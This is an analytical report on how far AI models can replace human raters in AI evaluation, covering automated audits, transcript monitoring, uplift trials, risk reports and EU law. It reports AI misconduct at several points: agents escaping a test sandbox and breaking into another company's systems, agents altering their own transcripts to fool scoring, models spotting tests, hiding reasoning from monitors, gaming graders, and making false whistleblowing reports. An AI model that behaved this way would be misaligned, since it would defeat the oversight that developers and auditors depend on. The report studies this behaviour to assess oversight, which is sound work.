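A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as the tested model finding signs of fraud at the company it works for. A second model, the auditor, invents the details, plays the users and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. If a line of conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back and try another. A third model, the judge, then scores the whole transcript for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions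 on 14 models.

Some models tried to report their employer for things the scenario itself described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models were following the pattern of a familiar story instead of weighing the harm. The reading matters because a score for whistleblowing would not have revealed this.

Reading the transcripts that the judge scored worst catches false alarms but misses bad behaviour that it scored as harmless, so someone also has to read a sample of the rest. For Bloom, a related tool from December 2025, Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models with their labels. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.86 with the human scores. That is encouraging, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and 0.86 is the result for the best of 11 judges. Without a second set of human labels, there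 is also no way to tell whether the model agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

Anthropic made a more direct comparison possible by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking others to find it. In March 2025, three of four research teams found it. That July, an AI agent found it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another model pooled the findings of many attempts. People did better, though the one team that failed had much less access to the model than the other three. The agent ran on a model that is now more than a year old, so the gap may well have closed.

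Evaluators can count bad behaviour correctly and still disagree about its cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested and newer models better behaved. They disagree about why. Newer models may have had better training, or they may be better at recognising tests, in which case their good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere. More automated audits of the same kind will not settle this, because a model that recognises one such test can probably recognise many others.

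### Reading the records of agents at work

An AI agent leaves a record of its actions and often of its written reasoning. Companies have far too many of these records for people to read. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to review the flagged transcripts at five minutes each.

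The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the search, but four cases are a small test, and Anthropic was using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude.

An earlier search by AI agents, covering about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of the four incidents. The agents never looked at the fourth because the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found that set while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. Nearly every study of automated raters compares their verdicts with people's verdicts on the same transcripts, and that comparison would not have revealed that some transcripts were missing from the search.

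People do more of the work after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

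Those transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their own records because they believed a program would score them. METR found small alterations by the agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. This weakens human and automated review equally, since both depend on the same text.

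OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, makes a good case for automated monitoring. The company's usual monitor of written reasoning was not running during the test, but OpenAI believes the monitor would have noticed the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even a person with good judgment could not have given that warning by reading transcripts a week later.

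But written reasoning may become a worse guide. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, has been developing monitors that inspect the numbers a model computes internally, partly by translating them into text.

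Anthropic already monitors real use with tools that read a model's internal numbers, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. Human raters can't set the standard for these tools in the usual way, because people can't read those numbers without a similar tool. The team has to check them indirectly, for example on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

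### Answers that need a biologist or a chemist

A layperson can usually tell that an answer is abusive, but not whether instructions for a laboratory procedure would work. Developers who want to know if a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon have therefore needed specialists to grade its answers. Specialists are expensive, and few have the right knowledge.

There is little public evidence on automated grading of these answers, partly because publishing the answers could be dangerous. The closest good evidence comes from exams. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to students' answers in economics and medicine, one grading criterion at a time. On 90 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least half of the human raters.

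The result is an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers tried about 56 combinations per criterion and needed only one to pass. Of all 5,787 combinations they evaluated, 42% passed. A developer who picked one combination in advance for every criterion would probably get a result between the two figures, and would have to check that combination on each criterion.

HealthBench provides similar evidence. When GPT-4.1 applied criteria that physicians had written, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. So specialists can probably write the criteria once and leave much of the grading to a model. This works worst for an answer that meets every criterion but contains an unlisted error, or for one that reaches the goal by a route the specialists had not considered. An expert who was not limited to the criteria might notice either one. As models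 come to know more than the people who write the criteria, answers that take unexpected routes will become more common.

### Trials with people

A model that gives good answers about biology may still be little use to someone who can't act on them. To test this, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work on a task with the model's help or with only ordinary resources such as a search engine. They call the difference between the groups' results uplift.

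In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still citing such trials in October 2026, when he defended the company's strict biological safeguards by pointing to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and to potential attempts at misuse that the company had seen and blocked (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

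A written plan is an imperfect measure of what someone can do in a laboratory. The research group Active Site ran a trial in summer 2025 in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people completed the core set that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

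The two trials used different tasks and different models, so they do not contradict each other. But a human or automated grader who had seen only written plans could not have predicted the laboratory result with any confidence. Both trials also used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

An automated rater can score the plans in a trial like this, and probably should. It can't replace the participants, because the trial measures what they manage to do. This is a form of the reaction claim, and it has held up well. The practical difficulty is that a laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and companies now release new models every few weeks, so the results often describe a model that few people still use.

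### Writing and reviewing risk reports

A risk report combines the results of the other roles into an argument for a conclusion, such as that the chance of a catastrophe is low. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the 186-page August 2026 edition, in which the company raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" because of the recent security incidents.

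AI models have a small formal role in evaluating safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Asking a model to criticise a long argument is sensible, since it may well find mistakes that tired people miss. But its review is a limited safeguard when the argument is about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

METR provides most of the outside human judgment. It reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

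METR's reviews have disagreed with Anthropic in ways that are hard to express as a rating. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A careful model could have caught the miscount. Judging that a correct conclusion lacked adequate support is harder, and nobody has published a test of whether models do it as well as METR.

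The disagreement in November was about the threshold Anthropic treats as an early warning, which is a doubling of its pace of progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above double.

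From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is less than two, so Anthropic's public wording was accurate for that indicator. Both organizations had the same number but disagreed about how to summarize it honestly. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, which seems right.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

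METR had far more access for this work than most outsiders get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, so even this outside human review relied partly on the developer's AI.

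Their main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With a range that wide, two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether the speedup was above a threshold of two.

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The terms of an earlier review, from October, were stricter in one respect: Anthropic could have vetoed its publication altogether. It redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes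 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's value as a check therefore depends heavily on its reputation and on its right to disclose that redactions exist. A model with the same access would have to earn the same trust, which would take more than a low error rate on past reports.

### Meta's product reviews

The closest case of a company automating risk assessment itself comes from outside frontier AI. For years, teams at Meta reviewed new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before launch to check whether they might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information. In 2025 Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to internal documents obtained by NPR.

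Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an immediate decision. The system lists the risks it has identified and the requirements the product must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that the product meets them. People review a project only if it involves new risks or the team asks them to. Previously, nothing reached users without a risk assessor's approval.

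One Meta employee who works with the reviews argued for keeping people: "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong." Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. But the documents show Meta considering automation for sensitive areas, including youth risk and AI safety.

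Meta has published no comparison between the automated reviews and the old ones, so we know that it adopted the automated reviews but not when, or whether, they matched the old ones. Such a comparison would be difficult because a reviewer's most useful contribution may be to stop a feature that would have caused trouble, and nobody can observe trouble that was prevented. The audits could at least show how often experienced reviewers would have decided differently.

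The change in who decides may matter more than the software. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't reward them for being careful about privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Even a very good automated reviewer depends on honest answers to its questionnaire, and the people who fill it in have a reason to make their product sound harmless. Meta's European headquarters will still oversee products for users in the European Union, where the law is stricter.

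### Deciding on release

Whoever decides on release has to weigh the findings from all the other roles against commercial pressure, competition and the benefits of the model. This decision can't be checked against a known correct answer, because if a company holds a model back, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm.

Executives decide whether to release a model, and people who see much of the same evidence can disagree sharply with them. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

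The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small minority at companies of this size. Still, the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only, but someone would still have to decide whether each model was safe enough to use internally. Anthropic's staff were already using its unreleased Model 2 heavily in August 2026, for tasks such as writing software and generating training data, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The August risk report has a section on the review a model goes through before the company starts using it internally.

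Having a human make the final decision helps only if the evidence behind it is sound. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Researchers already train models that learn to please an automated grader. Mills's sources also described internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. An executive who relies on tests of such a model could make a careful, accountable decision and still be wrong about what the model would do.

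## How long the claims lasted

The five older cases give a rough estimate of how long claims that a task needs human judgment usually hold, which would help developers and governments decide who should evaluate AI systems. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a claim failing, and on whether the next few years resemble the last sixty or the last three.

### Five claims and their dates

The table covers only the matching claim, that machines can't produce the ratings people produce. It leaves out the other meanings because no test result could settle them. A range means the evidence supports more than one date.

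| Task | Claim | Matched crowd raters | Matched experts | Adopted | Still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading essays | By 1966: a machine would fail on originality | No separate test | 1966–1995 | Spring 2024, in Texas | Essays written to fool the program (last tested in 2018) |
| Rating translations | 2002: programs are a stand-in for skilled judges | 2021 | June 2025 for ranking systems; October 2026 for finding errors, English to Russian | Within a few years of 2002, for research decisions | Wrong dialects, several less common languages |
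| Judging summaries | October 2020: people are "the gold-standard" | By 2020 | January 2025–November 2026 | No date | Books and other long texts |
| Recognising hate speech | April 2018: AI is "way short of human capabilities" | June 2024 at the earliest, possibly not yet | No clear test | By spring 2020 | Rating how severe a hateful comment is |
| Grading open-ended and professional work | October 2025: a grader is not "a full substitute" for experts | June 2023, against graduate students | 2025–2026, for some work with written criteria | 2025, for HealthBench scores | Much professional work, including GDPval's |

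Some of these entries need caveats. In 2002, Papineni and his colleagues treated skilled judges as the standard for evaluating translations, but they didn't predict that programs would never match them. For hate speech, the crowd column covers human raters in general, because the studies don't clearly separate laypeople from trained moderators.

The dates also show when someone published a result in which a program matched human raters, not when people stopped making the claim. In 2013, English teachers were still claiming that grading essays needs human judgment, 18 years after a program matched professional raters in the blind trial.

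### If claims fail at a steady rate

In the simplest model, every claim has the same chance of failing each year, however old it is. Then:

rate = number of failures ÷ total years that all the claims stood

chance of lasting t more years = exp(−rate × t)

A claim that still stands adds to the total number of years but not to the number of failures. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such claims out would make the failure rate look too high.

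How long the claims lasted can reasonably be counted in two ways. The earlier count uses the first decent match for each task. The later count requires stronger evidence, and by that standard the translation and hate speech claims still stand in December 2026. Both counts use 1995 for essays. For professional work, both use the October 2025 claim, which still stands.

| | Earlier count | Later count |
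|---|---|---|
| Essays | 29 years, failed | 29 years, failed |
| Translations | 23 years, failed | 24.4 years, standing |
| Summaries | 4.3 years, failed | 6.1 years, failed |
| Hate speech | 6.2 years, failed | 8.7 years, standing |
| Professional work | 1.2 years, standing | 1.2 years, standing |
| Total | 63.7 years, 4 failures | 69.4 years, 2 failures |
| Failures per year | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| Chance of lasting five more years | 73% | 87% |

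These percentages are imprecise because the earlier count includes only four failures. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of lasting five more years runs from about 45% to 92%. Changing a single date can also move the estimate substantially. If Page's narrow defeat of 1966 counts as a match, the essay claim lasted no time, and the 73% falls to 56%.

### If one technology reached them all

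The steady failure rate fits the dates of the failures poorly. In the earlier count, the claims about hate speech, summaries and translation all failed between June 2024 and June 2025, when they were 6, 4 and 23 years old. At 0.063 failures a year, each claim had about a 6% chance of failing in any given year, so the chance of all three failing in a year chosen in advance is about 1 in 4,400. The chance of all three failing within any twelve-month period since 2020 is still well under 1%.

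A better explanation is that large language models became good enough at reading to do all three jobs. If so, a claim's age hardly matters, and a forecaster should ask what current models can do.

Some of the clustering probably comes from when researchers ran the tests. For example, the translation metrics that matched experts in June 2025 dated from 2023. But dating the translation failure to 2023 still leaves three failures within about two years. Essays don't fit the explanation at all, since a program that counted commas and word lengths had matched human raters by 1995.

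Under the newer reading, the time for every claim starts in March 2023, when researchers first had GPT-4 rate summaries. The earlier count then has three failures in about 6.5 years, summed across claims, or 0.46 a year, and the later count has one failure in about 12 years, or 0.08 a year.

| Chance that a standing claim lasts five more years | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rate since each claim began | 73% | 87% |
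| Rate since March 2023 | 10% | 66% |

The 10% figure is too low because March 2023 is a starting point that is easy to pick in hindsight, and the 73% figure is too high because it includes decades when no program could read. Weighting the two readings equally gives 42% on the earlier count and 77% on the later one, so the definition of a match matters about as much as the choice of reading.

The readings also imply different outcomes for groups of claims. If ten claims each have an independent 73% chance of lasting five years, two or three will probably fail, and the chance that all ten survive is only about 4%. If the claims depend on the same technology, nearly all of them surviving or nearly all of them failing is much more likely. An institution that keeps people in ten jobs because models can't yet do them should plan for models becoming able to do several of those jobs at about the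 same time.

### Claims that nobody remembers

These five cases are well documented partly because machines eventually matched human graders. Researchers who build a successful grader have a reason to quote the people who doubted it would work, but few people quote the doubters who turned out to be right.

One correction is to count the unmatched tasks in the table's last column as separate claims, except for professional work, which is already in the count. The claim about essays written to fool a program dates from at least 2013, when the teachers raised the problem. The claims about translations into the wrong dialect, summaries of books and the severity of hateful comments can take the dates of their parent claims. This correction adds about 53 years and no failures to the earlier count.

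The steady-rate forecast then rises only from 73% to 84%, but the forecast based on the period since March 2023 rises from 10% to about 50%. Most of the apparent collapse in the need for human judgment after 2023 therefore depends on the choice of tasks. The 50% may be slightly high, because current language models would probably detect the nonsense essays that fooled e-rater, though nobody has published a test of this.

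Omar and colleagues' datasets are a useful comparison because they include many tasks on which machines did badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 73% to 80% of those where people agreed enough for the test to be informative. This is close to the earlier count, in which four out of five claims failed.

Even that collection leaves out work for which nobody has gathered several ratings of the same item, such as deciding whether to release a model. A high pass rate on tasks that are easy to turn into a dataset is weak evidence about this kind of work.

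Selection also affects the starting dates. The 2020 statement about summaries comes from a paper that was testing automatic metrics, so it dates from a time when researchers were working hard to overturn the claim. With a starting date of 2004, when ROUGE appeared, the claim lasted more than 20 years and the steady-rate forecast becomes 78%.

### Whether the finish line moved

In most of these cases, critics changed the test once a machine passed it. Defenders of automated raters often complain about this, but the critics often had a good reason.

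Translation is the clearest example of a fair change of test. The professional translators who overturned Microsoft's 2018 parity result applied their stricter test equally to human and machine translations. WMT's harder error-finding test was similarly fair, because its organisers also gave it to a second human annotator.

It was also fair to test essay-grading programs with nonsense, because an important exam needs a grader that works even when students try to fool it. But if someone cites the teachers' objection that programs use "different, cruder methods" to reject a program that grades accurately, they have replaced a prediction about grades with a claim that no grade could refute.

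The standard also shifted in the machines' favour, which gets less attention. The 2012 essay study applied an easier standard to programs than to human readers, and Calderon and colleagues give machines the largest cost margin when comparing them with experts.

A changed test is fair if people must also take it and if it measures something that users of the ratings need. It is more convincing if the critic describes it before seeing the machine's results. The hate speech claim, "way short of human capabilities", did not specify such a test, so people can disagree about whether it failed in 2024 or still stands.

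### Psychologists against formulas

Psychologists have spent much longer studying a related question, whether a professional or a formula makes better predictions about a person. Many of these predictions can be checked against what happened, such as whether a prisoner broke parole, so the studies can show which method is more accurate.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison between human judgment and mechanical prediction back to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees to count how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable for each one. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would do on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse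 at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, and the statistical method did at least as well in essentially all of them. Grove later assembled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In the 1996 count, 64 clearly favoured the statistical method, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the professional. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000.

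In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information the formula used and more. Grove had hoped to find areas where professionals do better, but the eight studies in which they did had nothing obvious in common. Experience and training made almost no difference.

The first test already cast doubt on the belief that prediction needs a trained professional, so how long the belief lasted reflects how long people went without checking it more than how fast formulas improved. The same could be true of some untested claims about evaluation. However, these formulas predicted outcomes, so their success is only indirect evidence about tasks where people's ratings are the standard.

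Practice changed very slowly. In *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), 98% of the clinical psychologists who responded used their own judgment to combine information and 31% used a formula. The most common reason they gave for not using a formula was that doing so is conceptually misguided.

Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, asked 585 clinicians, mostly in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, how they combine information about a patient. Of these, 80% said they used experience and judgment, and 11% said they used a statistical method. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so the lower figure for statistical methods doesn't show that their use fell. But 72 years after Meehl's book, most clinicians in this survey still relied on judgment.

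Stubbornness is only part of the explanation. Navandi and colleagues describe the accuracy gain from statistical models as modest and point out that few validated models for combining several kinds of information are ready to use. Who chooses the method probably matters too. Clinicians can usually decide how to reach a diagnosis, but the moderators at Meta and the temporary graders in Texas could not choose how their work was done, and their employers expected to save a lot of money.

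### Experts who gave dates

Most people who say that a task needs human judgment don't say when a machine will be able to do it, but AI researchers have been asked for such dates in surveys. The survey tasks involve doing things rather than rating them, but the answers show how well people in the field can predict when a machine will catch up.

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The median forecast was about 3 years for beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds, 6 for folding laundry and 10 for writing a good high school history essay. It was 43 years for routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

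The forecasts looked good at first. Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by February 2023, and judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts, was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Progress had been faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

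Deciding whether a milestone has happened takes judgment too. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the same list and agreed with Levermore on every milestone except the history essay, which Alexander counted as achieved in 2023 and Levermore did not.

When Grace's team repeated the survey in summer 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers surveyed had predicted, and none arrived on time or late. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. A poker program had already reached another in 2019, three years before the researchers predicted it for 2027.

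Alexander suspects that many researchers were giving a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. People who always say that a task is about six years away will be right if they happen to say it six years beforehand, but they will overestimate the time left when the task is nearly done.

The largest miss was in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, but it took three. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and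 that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

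Forecasters have done better over a single year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Over longer periods, researchers have also been poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. Researchers again expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't beaten the best players when Alexander checked in 2023.

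## Reasons to keep a person after machines match people

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, models may soon match people at most rating tasks. Several arguments for keeping a person would still apply, because they don't depend on the person being more accurate. Each applies to only some jobs, usually fewer than its supporters suggest.

### What European law requires

An institution must keep a person involved where the law requires it, even if its software has improved. Three EU laws require some human involvement in automated decisions, but the duties are narrower than people often assume.

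The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all online intermediaries since February 17, 2024 (European Sources Online). Users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform restricts their post or account. Article 20(6) requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means" (Council of the EU, 2022). The rule covers appeals over single posts, for which Meta has not publicly promised a human decision.

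The first decision can still be fully automatic if the platform tells the user. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaints rule. The Act also doesn't specify how long a supervisor must spend on a complaint, or even explicitly require the supervisor to read it. It does require most platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate, which may help users more than the complaints rule does.

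Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

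Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* reports the EU data protection board's view that removing a post or suspending an account may count as a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA/GDPR interplay* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who challenges an automated shortlist, after which a person must carry out a "meaningful review". The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a clerk pass the score along doesn't necessarily satisfy the law. But Article 22 doesn't require a person to make every decision, and it doesn't apply to judgments about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

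Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include programs that grade students or rank job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives December 2, 2027 as the date these rules start to apply to uses such as education and recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

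Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to step in, but it generally doesn't require anyone to check each result. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is an exception, since two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A European school could probably have a program grade most essays, as Texas does, and still comply if trained staff could overrule the program.

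None of these duties specifies who must judge whether an AI model is safe. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but it doesn't require people to do the judging. The law therefore mainly protects jobs in which someone hears appeals or oversees decisions about individuals. Legislators can also change their minds, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties only days before they were due to start in August 2026.

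### Someone to answer for the verdict

A person can be held accountable for a verdict, and expecting this can make people check more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer mistakes from trusting the aid too much.

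A person who approves verdicts without reading them adds little except someone to hold responsible, and even people who do read them can miss a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%. The researchers had planted the wrong suggestions. A good system would make mistakes much less often, which would probably make people less alert to them.

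The experts who reviewed automated grades for business-school cases had a similar problem. They accepted nearly all the grades, including many that were far from their own.

A human reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 verdicts and 20 are wrong. The reviewer corrects six of those but also overturns 1% of the 980 correct verdicts. That leaves 14 of the original mistakes and adds about 10 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to about 24.

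*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Adding a human reviewer is therefore likely to help least once a machine has overtaken people, which is when institutions will most want one for reassurance.

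Institutions can make reviewers more likely to catch a machine's mistakes by having them reach their own verdict before seeing the machine's. Institutions can also plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

The accountability argument works best for serious decisions that are few enough for a reviewer to examine properly, such as closing someone's account or releasing a model. The reviewer also needs the authority to say no. Accountability is a poor reason to have people approve thousands of routine labels a day.

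### When the reaction is the result

Some tests measure what people do, so no rater can replace the people taking part. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. Raters could only have guessed which conversations would change minds. Trials of whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work need participants for the same reason.

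Simulated participants are the obvious alternative, and they have done surprisingly well on surveys. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

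Models can also predict the results of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was about as high for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. However, the predicted effects were generally too large, which matters a lot when estimating how dangerous a persuasive model is, though little when choosing between two messages.

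Simulated people also tend to be too similar. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found that the average answers of ChatGPT's simulated Americans were fairly accurate, but their answers varied less than those of real Americans. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later. A safety test may need to include unusual people, because a manipulative chatbot could do serious harm even if it affected only one user in a thousand.

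Human novices are harder to replace with a model in studies of dangerous laboratory work, because the model has to pretend not to know things and cannot make physical mistakes such as spilling a sample. A text-only simulation would have had trouble predicting the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which language models gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks.

Newer models may simulate people much better than GPT-4 did, but researchers can only find out by comparing the simulations with real people. They will need to repeat the comparison when a new model persuades or teaches in a way that earlier participants never encountered. A sensible compromise is to screen thousands of messages on simulated readers and then test the most worrying ones on real readers. Trials would then still need human participants, though fewer of them, but this gives no reason to keep people as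 graders of the results.

### Who checks the automated rater

Developers usually check automated raters against human labels, so it seems someone must keep supplying them. Slang changes and new models fail in new ways, so a rater that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

The number of labels can be quite small, though. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes how to correct a machine's results with a random sample of human labels. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

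corrected rate = machine's rate on all items + (human rate − machine's rate) on the sample

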